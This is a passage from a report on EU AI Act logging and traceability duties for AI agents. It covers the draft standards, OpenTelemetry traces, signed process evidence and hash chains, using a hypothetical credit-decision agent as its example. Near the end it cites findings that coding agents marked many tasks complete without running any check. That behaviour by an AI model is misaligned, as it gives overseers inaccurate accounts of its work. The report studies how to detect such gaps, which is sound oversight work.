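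### Agents under the Act's existing definitions

The European Commission considers that the Act's ordinary rules apply to agents through the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models. An agent usually contains a general-purpose model and normally counts as an AI system because it has some kind of interface. The Commission calls its thinking preliminary and leaves open whether agents will need further measures.

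The Act's definition of an AI system supports this view, since it covers machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent that queries a bureau and sends letters meets that definition. The Act therefore applies to agents, though how well its duties fit them is a separate question.

Some rules apply to agents that are not high-risk. The Commission points to the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which may require safeguards in an agent's design. Since 2 August 2026, transparency duties have applied to agents that interact with people or generate content. For example, a shopping assistant might have to identify itself as AI, but Article 12 would not require it to keep logs.

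The amending regulation mentions agentic AI among emerging technologies in a new Annex XIV, whose codes describe which systems an outside assessment body is competent to check. The annex adds no logging duties, and it will not affect the credit agent, because providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance.

Whether the full set of duties applies depends on how a system is classified. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems on 19 May 2026. It extended the consultation to 23 July and said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy. The Commission also plans to issue guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the duties of providers and deployers, according to its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

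Article 6(3) exempts some systems that Annex III would otherwise make high-risk. The system must pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
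- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating a document

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before sale, register the system in an EU database and show that documentation to an authority on request. The amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

As the law firm Cuatrecasas explains, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation is not preparatory under the draft guidelines. A verdict that a payslip is forged is an evaluation, so the guidelines leave little room to split the credit agent into parts and call its document sub-agent preparatory.

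A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption. Profiling, as the GDPR defines it, includes using personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation or reliability, which the credit agent does when it computes affordability. A separate program that only converted photographs of payslips into text could probably qualify.

### The companies that supply models and tools

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to document how they trained and tested each model, and to give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Annexes XI and XII, listed in EU-OSHA (2024), set out what the documentation and information must contain. Article 53 does not require providers to log what their models do in each customer's system.

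Developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate and reduce those risks. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it falls in this group. A developer may therefore have more duties because its model works well in agents, but these duties concern the model's wider risks and would seldom produce a record of a single loan refusal.

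A contract links the two sets of duties. Article 25(4) (European Commission, *Article 25*) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment extended this requirement to suppliers of AI models and made breaches subject to the €15 million or 3% fine. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, except those supplying general-purpose models.

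For the credit agent, the agreement with the model's developer should cover notice of new versions, access to call records and help after an incident. Article 25(4) applies fairly clearly to the bureau if the software company buys the bureau's service and builds it into the agent, but if the lender connects its own bureau account, the software company may have no contract with the bureau. An agent that finds and uses new tools while running makes this problem worse, because no one can sign agreements with the tools' suppliers before knowing who they are.

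CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act. A lender's role can also change. It can become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the purpose of a general-purpose assistant, by putting its own name on a high-risk system, or by substantially modifying one.

The original company must then supply technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. It is exempt if it clearly specified that its system may not be changed into a high-risk one. A lender that wants to adapt a general assistant for loan decisions should therefore read the terms first, because it could take on all of a provider's duties without any right to the information it needs to meet them.

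### When a new tool or model is a substantial modification

Developers often replace an agent's model, add tools or rewrite its instructions, and any of these changes may count as a substantial modification. Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A conformity assessment is the process by which a provider shows that its system meets those requirements.

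After a substantial modification, the system needs a new conformity assessment. Whoever made the change is responsible for it, so a lender that adds a tool may become the provider. The Act does not classify particular changes to agents, but its definition of substantial modification suggests the following results.

| Change to the credit agent | Planned in the original assessment? | Likely result |
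|---|---|---|
| The lender raises its income cut-off within a range the provider tested | Yes | Not substantial |
| The provider installs a new model version and completes the tests described in its file | Yes | Not substantial |
| The provider installs a different model without such a plan, and errors in reading payslips increase | No | Substantial, because accuracy suffers |
| The lender adds a tool that checks the format of postcodes | No | Probably not substantial, because compliance is unaffected |
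| The lender adds a tool that reads applicants' bank transactions | No | Probably substantial, because it brings new data and risks into the decision |
| The lender also uses the agent to price life insurance | No | Substantial, because the purpose changes |

Providers therefore benefit a lot from planning changes. Annex IV requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of the measures that will keep the system compliant, so a sentence such as "we may update the model from time to time" would not be enough. For a new model, the measures could be a fixed set of test applications, limits on the error rate and a rule for returning to the old version.

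Article 43(4) expressly exempts planned changes to systems that continue to learn after sale. Replacing one fixed model with another is not learning in the ordinary sense, so the provider would have to rely on the general definition, which also excludes changes the provider planned. It is less clear whether an agent's memory counts as learning. If stored notes from earlier applications gradually changed how the agent treated new ones, the provider would be wise to describe and test that effect before sale.

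The credit agent may also behave differently if the model's developer updates a hosted model without notice, even when neither the software company nor the lender has changed anything. The first logging purpose in Article 12 covers events relevant to identifying a substantial modification, so the agent should log the model version and tool settings for every run. Without these records, the software company could see that refusals rose in March but could not tell whether a new model was the cause.

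The same issue affects agents sold before December 2027, which lose their exemption after a significant change in design. Under recital 177 of the 2024 Act, such a change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But an older agent may never have had a conformity assessment under the Act, so its provider may be unable to argue that it planned the change in that assessment. If the developer retired the underlying model in 2029, replacing it could bring the agent under all the high-risk duties, even if the lender wanted the agent to do exactly the same job.

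## Turning the EU duty to log into technical standards, 2023 to 2026

Article 12 of the AI Act sets purposes for logs but lets most providers choose which fields to record. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that it also leaves the format open. Two companies selling credit agents could therefore build very different logs and each believe in good faith that it complied. A harmonised standard would remove much of the doubt about which logs comply.

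The European standards bodies hope to fill the gap with two documents. The first, prEN 18229-1, is a draft European standard on logging. It relies on the second, ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard in preparation. Neither gives providers a presumption of conformity yet.

### From the request to the drafts

In May 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including record-keeping through logging (request M/593). The catalogue entry for prEN 18229-1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, also lists a later request, M/613.

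The committee first planned one document on several topics. StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* invited comments by December 2024 on a working draft that already referred to ISO/IEC 24970 for logging. A year later, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), prEN 18229-1 still covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, and the committee expected to open it to public comment (the "enquiry") on 23 January 2026. The committee then split the text, and Part 1, now on logging alone, reached enquiry on 28 May, four months late. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) lists transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3.

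Commission officials told the committee in November 2025 that the delays came largely from a shortage of technical expertise. They also said the Commission would check each requested standard before it went to enquiry. These checks take time early on, but they should make the Commission less likely to refuse to cite a finished standard.

In Serbia the enquiry on Part 1 closed on 27 July, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). CEN plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027, six months before the high-risk duties start for credit agents. The Commission would then have to cite it, which took about three months after adoption for EN 18286, the quality management standard. A similar interval would leave providers about three months to adapt their logs. If publication slipped by half a year, the duties would start without the standard.

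ISO/IEC 24970 is further along. National bodies finished voting on a draft in February 2026, and *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it had reached the final-draft stage by June.

### What prEN 18229-1 requires of a provider

The European draft defines an event as any change of state or circumstances over time. The definition includes an expected change that does not occur, which is useful for agents. If the credit agent should wait for a bureau report but carries on without one, the missing report is an event. A note adds that events can form a sequence or a causal chain. The examples come mostly from machinery and IT operations, such as a temperature reading, a device switching off, processor load or a drop in accuracy, and none involves a tool call or a handover between agents.

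The draft gives traceability a fairly narrow meaning. The logs must let an authority or the provider reconstruct enough of how the system functioned to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log without the model version would probably not meet this requirement. But a log could show that the correct version of the agent was used for its intended purpose and still not help the lender explain why it refused a particular applicant.

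The provider has to choose a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose, based on the characteristics of each hazardous situation it has identified. Some characteristics bring extra requirements. For example, if any of the harm is irreversible, the logs must last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Most wrongful refusals are reversible because the lender can reconsider them, but a discriminatory refusal of a loan for urgent medical treatment might not be. A provider that took this possibility seriously could need to keep logs for much longer than the Act's six-month minimum.

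The free text of prEN 18229-1 ends partway through the table of traceability levels. The rest of that table, the rules on storage and the lists of events are not public. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body, does publish the full list of contents, which gives the headings of the remaining clauses:

- how to identify the events to log, and how to reassess that choice continually
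- storage, retention, protection and privacy
- events that help to analyse hazardous situations
- events that indicate a potential substantial modification
- events for the provider's post-market monitoring
- events that help the deployer monitor the system
- additional records for remote biometric identification
- technical documentation and instructions for use

The lists of events closely follow the purposes in Article 12. An annex matches the standard's clauses to the Act's requirements, and the Commission cannot cite a standard without such an annex.

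A provider cannot follow prEN 18229-1 on its own, because the draft makes content from three other documents compulsory: EN 18286, ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18228 (on risk management). The definitions of hazard and harm come from prEN 18228, which was still in development in July. A delay to prEN 18228 could therefore delay the logging standard too.

### What ISO/IEC 24970 adds

CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft that national bodies voted on, requires organisations to consider risk when they decide which events a system detects, which events are relevant and which of those to log. A log entry can include a timestamp, an identifier for its source, an event code, the data itself and a severity rating.

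The draft also mentions "decision handoffs" between AI systems as a possible source of log data. The term describes the document sub-agent's report to the main agent quite well, but the passage only gives examples and does not require anyone to log such handoffs.

A stronger provision requires logging functions to allow connections between events to be traced where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. The credit agent appears to meet all three conditions, since managing the risk of mixed-up bureau reports requires connecting each report to the decision that followed. This provision is the closest the public text of either draft comes to requiring an agent trace.

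The clause on technical documentation is more precise than the logging provisions in ISO/IEC 42001. Where applicable, the documentation must justify the criteria for choosing which events to log, specify the log's data structures, describe interfaces with other systems and explain what happens if the log runs out of memory. An auditor could test the credit agent's logs against this documentation.

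The draft sorts the triggers for logging into three groups:

- **operation**, such as software errors, unusual inputs and user requests
- **automated monitoring**, such as checks for bias or for model drift, a gradual change in how well a model performs
- **human oversight**

Its free text ends partway through the clause on designing the log, so the details of these triggers are not public. The clauses on what to log and who may access the log are also not public, and neither is the annex with the information model (a sample structure for the data).

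*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German electrotechnical association VDE, summarises the missing parts. Logs must record the details of each error and how the system handled it, including retries, escalation and recovery. They must also record times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The information model is an optional sample that organisations can adapt, so two providers could both conform to the standard but produce logs that the same software cannot read.

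According to Smith, the international standard supplies the technical foundation, and the European standard adapts it to the Act and creates the presumption of conformity. The European standard also matters because ISO/IEC 24970 lets organisations choose their method of managing risk, and one of its two examples, ISO/IEC 23894, is largely about risks to the organisation. A lender that used only that method might log bad loans carefully but barely log wrongful refusals. prEN 18229-1 defines harm as injury to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights, which makes wrongful refusals much harder to leave out.

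Anyone can buy the consultation drafts. DIN sells prEN 18229-1 from €90.50, and the 2025 version of ISO/IEC 24970 costs slightly more. But the committee's work between published drafts is confidential. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request is reasonable because the standards may determine what evidence exists when a rejected applicant complains.

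### From a hazard to a log entry

The software company could apply the two drafts to a mixed-up bureau report in four steps:

1. **Identify the hazard.** The bureau may return a report on someone else with the same name.
2. **Describe the hazardous situation.** The agent computes the applicant's affordability from a stranger's debts. This could interfere with the applicant's right to the protection of personal data, and prEN 18229-1 counts such interference as harm even if the applicant never notices it.
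3. **Find an event that would reveal it.** The date of birth on the report differs from the one on the application. The host program has to compare the two dates after every query, or there will be no event to log.
4. **Write the log entry.** The host program records the mismatch, using the parts that ISO/IEC 24970 suggests.

| Part of the entry | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | 2027-12-06T10:02:15Z |
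| Source identifier | Host program of the credit agent, version 3.2 |
| Event code | Identity mismatch |
| Data | Run 8817; application 4471; bureau report 2093; dates of birth differ |
| Severity | High |

The entry leaves out the dates of birth because an investigator can look them up in the two documents. The run number connects the mismatch to the affordability figure and the letter. The host program should also stop the run and alert an employee, because logging alone would not protect the applicant. If the comparison fails to run, the program should log that too, as an expected change that did not occur.

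Suppose the lender later finds that the agent sometimes uses an outdated report on the right person. The dates of birth match, so the error doesn't show up in the log. This is a clear reason to reassess the list of events, and the company might add a check on the age of each report.

The method's weakness is that the log can reveal only hazards someone has already thought of. The introduction to ISO/IEC 24970 states that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. This is a bigger problem for an agent than for a scoring model because an agent can go wrong in more ways. A sensible provider would log every tool call anyway, and use the hazard analysis to decide which extra checks to run and which entries should raise an alarm. This means storing and protecting more personal data.

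### The interaction-trace gap

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that logs of this kind can miss the failures that matter most. The logs describe the system through its inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors. But according to the paper, when people and AI work together, many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation, oversight that nobody really exercises, and misunderstandings that nobody repairs. It calls system-level logs "conformance-insufficient" for high-risk work that people and AI do together.

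Its two examples are an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A system log might have contained the chatbot's answer but no error message and no sign that the passenger was relying on the answer as the airline's word.

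The paper proposes a minimum record with six elements. The credit agent refuses loans without human involvement, so the table describes a hypothetical case in which an employee approves each refusal.

| Element | Possible record for the credit agent | Public information on the two logging drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers of authority | The agent passes the file to the employee | ISO/IEC 24970 defines transfer of control and mentions handoffs as a source of log data |
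| Declared and observed role | The agent officially only advises, but the employee accepts every refusal | Logs must help verify that the system stays within its intended purpose |
| Oversight checkpoints | The employee opened the file for 20 seconds and approved the refusal | Human oversight is one of the triggers for logging |
| Repair | The employee corrects an income figure and the agent recalculates | VDE mentions escalation and recovery, but only after system errors |
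| Grounding (signs of shared understanding) | The employee confirms what the agent counted as regular income | Nothing specific |
| Ownership of the final decision | The name of the employee responsible for the refusal | User identifiers where privacy permits; reviewers' identities for remote biometric identification |

The drafts therefore go some way towards getting handovers and human intervention recorded, but do much less to show whether the intervention was any good. For example, a log that contained only "approved" would satisfy a trigger for human oversight, although the employee could hardly have checked the payslips in 20 seconds.

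The objection reads too much into Article 12, which does not mention shared understanding. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues more carefully that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty and still fail to support human oversight, for which Article 14 is the stronger legal basis. That seems right. A lender whose main safeguard is an employee's approval will need evidence that the approval was real, whichever article an authority relies on.

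*Engaged AI Governance* (2026), a case study, describes a company that installed a tool to let its developers trace model calls and diagnose errors. The tool recorded which customer organisation used the system, but not which person oversaw the result. The study treats this as a gap under Article 12, although the provision it cites applies only to remote biometric identification. To close the gap, the company would have had to change how users log in. Identifying individual users might also have conflicted with data privacy, because records of who approved what also document employees' performance.

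prEN 18229-3 may cover more of this ground. It sets requirements for human oversight, and the German enquiry on it ran until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. Its detailed requirements are not public either. Part 1 does not include Part 3 among the documents whose content it makes compulsory, so if Part 3 requires a record of approvals, a provider could follow the logging standard without keeping one.

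Providers do not have to wait for it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a requirement from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, to log important actions an AI system takes on its own initiative. The logs must include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the decision. The requirement is voluntary, and the logs would not show that an employee approves everything in 20 seconds unless the lender also logged when the employee opened each file.

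## What a record of an agent run must contain, 2023 to 2026

While the standards bodies drafted logging standards, AI developers and researchers asked what someone would need to know about an agent's actions to hold anyone responsible for them.

### The early proposals

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, proposed that whoever runs an agent should give its user a ledger of the agent's actions. A ledger slows the agent down much less than asking a person to approve each step. But actions that people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions they approve first. The credit agent's refusal letter is fairly easy to reverse because the lender can reconsider, although the applicant may by then have borrowed elsewhere at a worse rate.

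Shavit and colleagues also suggested showing users everything an agent receives from tools and other agents, so that users could notice a third party trying to manipulate the agent. They proposed giving each running copy of an agent a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, traceable to the person responsible. Identification could generally stay optional, but a bank or tool provider could refuse to deal with an unidentified agent when money or private data were at stake.

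Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, developed such ideas into three groups of measures:

- **Agent identifiers** tell other parties that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. An attached "agent card" could list its tools, permissions and goals, and the people and companies behind it.
- **Real-time monitoring** checks actions as they happen and can stop them.
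- **Activity logs** record selected inputs and outputs, so that investigators can work out later what went wrong.

Monitoring can work without stored logs. A filter, for example, can block a message without keeping a copy, which helps customers who worry about confidentiality.

Chan and colleagues suggest that the level of detail in a log should depend on the risk. They mention separate logs for tool use, memory and internal reasoning, and argue that some logs should be kept after the agent is retired because harm can take a long time to appear. Bias in a hiring agent, for example, may become visible only after hundreds of decisions. They do not recommend immediate adoption and call for more work on the measures' side effects.

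*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to keep detailed records of their own activity automatically, which is an advantage over human workers. But it found that visibility remained limited in practice.

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 items of information on each of 30 agents available by the end of 2025. The agents are widely used, general-purpose products: 12 chat assistants with tools, five browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. An agent that only decides on loans would not have qualified. The researchers used public documents and demos and did not test the agents. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four agents.

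Ten of the 30 agents provided detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning. Six showed a summary of their reasoning but no detailed traces of tool use. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit.

These figures cover what developers document publicly, and a developer may well keep fuller logs in private. For many of the business platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell whether customers can monitor individual runs. A lender choosing a product would still have to ask about this before buying.

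Agents identified themselves less consistently. Seven had stable, published technical details that let a website recognise them, while six looked much like an ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests so that the receiving site could verify their origin. For 21 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI.

The index has eight safety fields for each agent, covering areas such as testing and containment. Across all agents, 135 of the 240 fields had no public information. Business platforms, the agents in the sample most similar to the credit agent, had the highest share of fields with no public information, at 66%.

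### Why the input and output are not enough

A log of inputs and outputs is usually enough for a static model, but it can be misleading for an agent. Suppose an applicant reports a monthly income of €2,250, living expenses of €1,480 and existing debt repayments of €310, and asks for a loan that would cost €400 a month. That leaves €460, which is enough, but the agent refuses the loan. In step 3, the sub-agent could not open one of the three payslips, so it averaged the other two and reported an income of €2,150, which left only €360. Neither the form nor the refusal letter shows this.

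The record must therefore include what each tool and sub-agent returned. It should also separate requests from completed actions. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 sessions of work by AI coding agents. Of the 3,548 file changes the agents requested, 40 (about 1%) never succeeded but would still appear in a log of requests alone. Even that error rate would be a problem for a lender that used such a log to tell applicants whether it had sent them a letter.

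The trace should also include any memory notes the agent read, such as a warning that a certain employer's payslips tend to include one-off bonuses. It should record what the notes contained at the time, because the agent may have rewritten them since.

The same goes for the model, the instructions and the tool descriptions. A company may request a model by a general name and receive whichever version the developer currently runs under that name, so the trace needs to include both the name requested and the version used. Some models accept a seed, a number that makes a rerun more likely, but not certain, to produce the same result. A rerun therefore cannot replace a record of the original run.

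Sub-agents need an explicit link to the agent that started them, because matching their logs by time can miss most connections. Khan and K S found 24 pairs of sessions in which one session reused files that the other had produced. A rule that linked sessions no more than ten minutes apart identified only six of the pairs, and the median gap was 8.8 days. The credit agent's sub-agent replies within seconds, but matching by time would still not separate applications that the lender processes at once.

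The last difficulty is that no single company sees the whole run. Chan and colleagues note that whoever runs an agent can see how a tool affected its behaviour, while the tool's provider sees only the requests that reach its own service. In the example, the lender knows what the bureau returned but not which of the bureau's records it came from. Similarly, Staufer and colleagues write that when businesses build their own agents on a platform, the platform cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect the model. The companies can join their logs only if they agree beforehand to pass along a common run number.

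### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for data about running software. A trace in its format consists of spans, each of which records the start and end of one piece of work and links to the span that started it. These links form a tree, in which a sub-agent's work appears under the step that started it.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* standardize the names of operations, such as `invoke_agent` and `execute_tool`, and of the fields that describe them. The fields for invoking an agent have four levels.

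| Level | Main fields |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation; provider of the model |
| Required where available or applicable | Agent's identifier, name and version; conversation identifier; data source; model requested; type of any error |
| Recommended | Model that answered; settings such as randomness; amount of text going in and out |
| Opt-in | System instructions; the messages themselves |

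The last row matters most for a lender. A trace can follow the conventions in full and still omit what the applicant wrote, what the payslips contained and what the developer instructed the agent to do. This default is sensible, because many companies collect traces to find bugs or control costs and have no good reason to store customers' documents. A lender that needs the content must switch these fields on or store the content elsewhere. It would also have to add its own fields, such as the application number and the name of the employee responsible.

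OpenTelemetry still marks its AI conventions as in development. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI fields in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. These included adding details of tool calls and conventions for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting agents to tools. Anyone keeping traces to be read several years later should therefore store the version of the conventions with each trace.

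Software makers are already using these fields, although there is no stable version yet. According to Honeycomb, which sells monitoring tools, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code fills in many of them itself, including the conversation, the model requested and the tool's name.

### Agentic Process Evidence

An investigator needs to be able to find the trace of a run. An applicant who complains will quote the reference on the refusal letter, but that reference did not exist when the run began. *Agentic process evidence*, published in October 2026 by two employees of the software company JFrog, proposes a two-part format that starts from the outcome and leads back to the sessions that produced it. A session is one run or conversation of an agent.

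| Part | Mandatory fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| Session log | Session identifier; name and version of the software that runs the agent; at least one event, with its identifier, type and time | Parent session; agent's name and version; model requested and model used; outcomes the session affected |
| Signed statement | Outcome and its hash; type of process; software used; result; owner; start and end times; who created the statement and when | Links to the session logs, with their hashes; tools; policies and other inputs; human reviewers; summary |

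When the work is finished, a program that the agent cannot access signs the statement, which contains the hash of every session log it cites. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A separate checkpoint can then block the outcome if the statement is missing, the signature is invalid or a log no longer matches its hash. For the credit agent, the checkpoint could run just before the letter is sent and hold any credit refusal without a usable record for an employee.

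The format grew out of software development, but one of its invented examples resembles a credit decision. In it, a support agent reads a customer's case, applies a 14-day refund policy and refuses the refund in 17 seconds, without a human reviewer. The owner field contains the support platform's shared address. The company may leave out the session log if the log contains another company's product secrets.

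Both choices would be weak in a record of a loan decision. A shared address does not identify anyone who can answer for the decision, and without the session log the statement proves little more than that there was a refusal. A lender adopting the format would do better to require the session logs, the parent session and the models, and to name an employee as owner. The paper describes the format but reports no results from using it, so it is still unclear how much work it creates in practice.

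### The credit agent's trace

The refusal described earlier could produce the trace below. The names in the second column follow the pattern in Honeycomb's guide to the conventions.

| Step | Operation | Time (UTC) | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `execute_tool read_application` | 10:14:02 | Application 4477 | Income €2,250; expenses €1,480; loan repayment €400 |
| 2 | `execute_tool query_bureau` | 10:14:05 | Applicant's details from step 1 | Report 2101: debt repayments of €310 |
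| 3 | `invoke_agent document_checker` | 10:14:09 | Three payslips | Two of three read; average income €2,150 |
| 4 | `execute_tool compute_affordability` | 10:14:21 | Results of steps 1 to 3 | 2,150 − 1,480 − 310 = €360, below €400 |
| 5 | `execute_tool send_letter` | 10:14:23 | Refusal, template 7 | Letter 4477-R sent |

The lender can record facts that apply to the whole run once, at the top: the run number; the versions of the host program, instructions and tool descriptions; the model requested and the model that answered; any memory notes the agent read; and the employee responsible. Each entry also needs its own identifier and the identifier of the entry that triggered it.

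A real trace would be longer, with a span for each model call between the steps and a branch for the sub-agent under step 3. In that branch, an investigator could see which payslip failed to open and whether the sub-agent tried again. Without it, the investigator could tell from "two of three read" that something went wrong, but not what.

### Chaining the entries

An employee could hide the sub-agent's failure by changing "two of three read" in step 3 to "three of three read". The figures would still add up, so nobody reading the trace would notice, but a hash chain can reveal the change.

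Let H be a hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256. The same data always give the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that share one. Write e(i) for the entry at step i, h(i) for the string stored with it, and || for joining two pieces of data end to end. Starting from an agreed value h(0), the host program computes for every entry

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || e(i))

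so that each string depends on the current entry and, through the previous string, on everything before it. Khan and K S use this construction with SHA-256 for their own record of coding sessions, and Naik and colleagues describe a hashed ledger built from OpenTelemetry traces.

Now call the altered entry e′(3). To verify the log, an auditor starts from h(0) and recomputes each string:

1. Steps 1 and 2 match, because nobody has touched them.
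2. At step 3 the auditor computes h′(3) = H(h(2) || e′(3)). The entry has changed, so the result differs from the stored h(3), and the auditor has found the alteration.
3. If the employee has also replaced h(3) with h′(3), step 3 matches. But at step 4 the auditor computes H(h′(3) || e(4)), which differs from the stored h(4).
4. If the employee has replaced h(4) and h(5) as well, every step matches and the chain verifies.

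An employee who can edit the log and run the hash function can therefore rewrite everything from step 3 onwards and still produce a valid chain. The new chain ends in h′(5) instead of h(5), so only someone who has kept the original h(5) can notice the change.

Cutting off the end of the chain is even easier, because what remains is always a valid chain. If the employee deletes step 5 to hide that the letter went out, h(1) to h(4) still satisfy the formula without recalculation.

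An outside anchor remedies both problems. At the end of each run, the lender sends h(5) and the number of entries to someone it does not control, such as its auditor or a time-stamping service. The recipient learns almost nothing about the applicant from the hash but can later confirm which chain existed at 10:14.

| What happened to the log | Found by the chain alone? | Found with h(5) held outside? |
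|---|---|---|
| Someone edited step 3 only | Yes | Yes |
| Someone edited step 3 and recomputed h(3) to h(5) | No | Yes |
| Someone deleted step 5 | No | Yes |
| Someone rewrote the chain before h(5) left the building | No | No |
| The agent made a second bureau query that nobody logged | No | No |
| The sub-agent reported three payslips read when it had read two | No | No |

The fourth row concerns timing. A lender that sends its anchors once a day gives a dishonest employee up to a day to rewrite the log, so it makes sense to send one after every run. This takes little computing. The prototype that Khan and K S built verified about 126,000 entries a second.

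If the host program also adds a digital signature to h(5) using a secret key, an intruder without the key cannot pass off a rewritten chain as genuine. But an employee who has the key can sign the new chain. *Agentic process evidence* therefore requires the signing key and the stored logs to be out of reach of any tool the agent can call. The lender should also keep both from the team that runs the agent.

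### Valid records that are incomplete or untrue

Hash chains and signatures cannot address the last two rows of the table. Zhao proves this for omissions, and the argument also applies to the credit agent. If the agent queries the bureau twice one morning but logs only the first query, the log is identical, down to the last hash and signature, to the one it would have produced by querying once. Any test that uses only the log must therefore give the same answer in both cases, so a test that certified the log as complete would be wrong when the agent had queried twice.

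In an experiment that Zhao cites, researchers omitted or falsified 28 entries in the log that an agent's own software kept. The software's hash chain revealed none of these changes, while a log kept outside the software revealed all of them. The experiment was small, but its result for omissions matches what the proof predicts.

A complete record therefore needs a second source, independent of the agent and the team running it, that records the same actions. In an example by Zhao, an agent's validly signed log lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses, but the company's mail gateway, which every external email has to pass through, shows four. The gateway's record does not prove that the agent sent the fourth email, because a person might have used the same account. Giving the agent its own account would settle the question.

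Some of the credit agent's steps are also recorded elsewhere. The bureau logs the queries it receives, the lender's mail system records letters, and the applicant has a copy of the form. No one outside the lender records the affordability calculation, but anyone can redo it from the other entries. The document check is the hardest step to verify because the only record of it comes from the sub-agent. The lender could have the host program independently log which files opened successfully, but it would have to keep the payslips to check whether the sub-agent read them correctly.

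How much evidence someone needs also depends on the claim. If the lender says its agent never queries the bureau twice for one application, a single duplicate in the bureau's log refutes it. To confirm the claim, an auditor would need the bureau's complete log for the period and have to match every query to an application. Companies that advertise complete logs seldom mention this matching.

Untrue entries are a more common problem than forged ones. In the sessions that Khan and K S studied, agents marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing files. For 186 of them (58%), the agent ran no test or other check between editing the files and marking the item complete. The work may have been fine in many of those cases, but a signed log would prove only that the agent had marked the items complete. The trace should therefore contain each tool's result as well as the agent's statement about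 it. The section on explaining what an agent did discusses whether the agent's recorded reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

### Personal data in traces

The detail that makes a trace useful to an investigator also makes it sensitive. The full trace of one loan application contains a person's income, debts, employer and address, and perhaps a payslip that shows sick leave. Under the GDPR's data minimisation principle, an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. Traces also capture data nobody meant to keep. Khan and K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records across 16 of their 45 sessions.

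Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over more of people's activities, information about agents may amount to information about their users. They note that some cloud companies offer business customers access to language models without logging. A lender could choose this option for privacy and then be unable to reconstruct a disputed refusal. Lenders are in a somewhat easier position than companies with general-purpose assistants because they have a clear reason to keep evidence about credit decisions. That reason justifies keeping the figures from an applicant's payslips much more than it justifies keeping the applicant's medical history.

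Four techniques reduce the conflict.

**Redaction** removes data before storage. Khan and K S record only fields on a permitted list, replace anything that resembles a password, and leave out messages and tool output by default. This protects people well because data that was never stored cannot leak. However, their record could show that a document check took place but not that it produced €2,150, so a lender would need a longer list of permitted fields. Redaction has to come before hashing, because blacking out a line afterwards changes the hash and makes an honest correction look like tampering.

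**Pseudonyms** replace a name with a code. A plain hash is a poor code because people can guess the input. A century has only about 36,500 dates of birth, so a computer can hash them all in a fraction of a second and find the match. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this. As long as the lender can link the code back to the applicant, the GDPR still treats the log as personal data.

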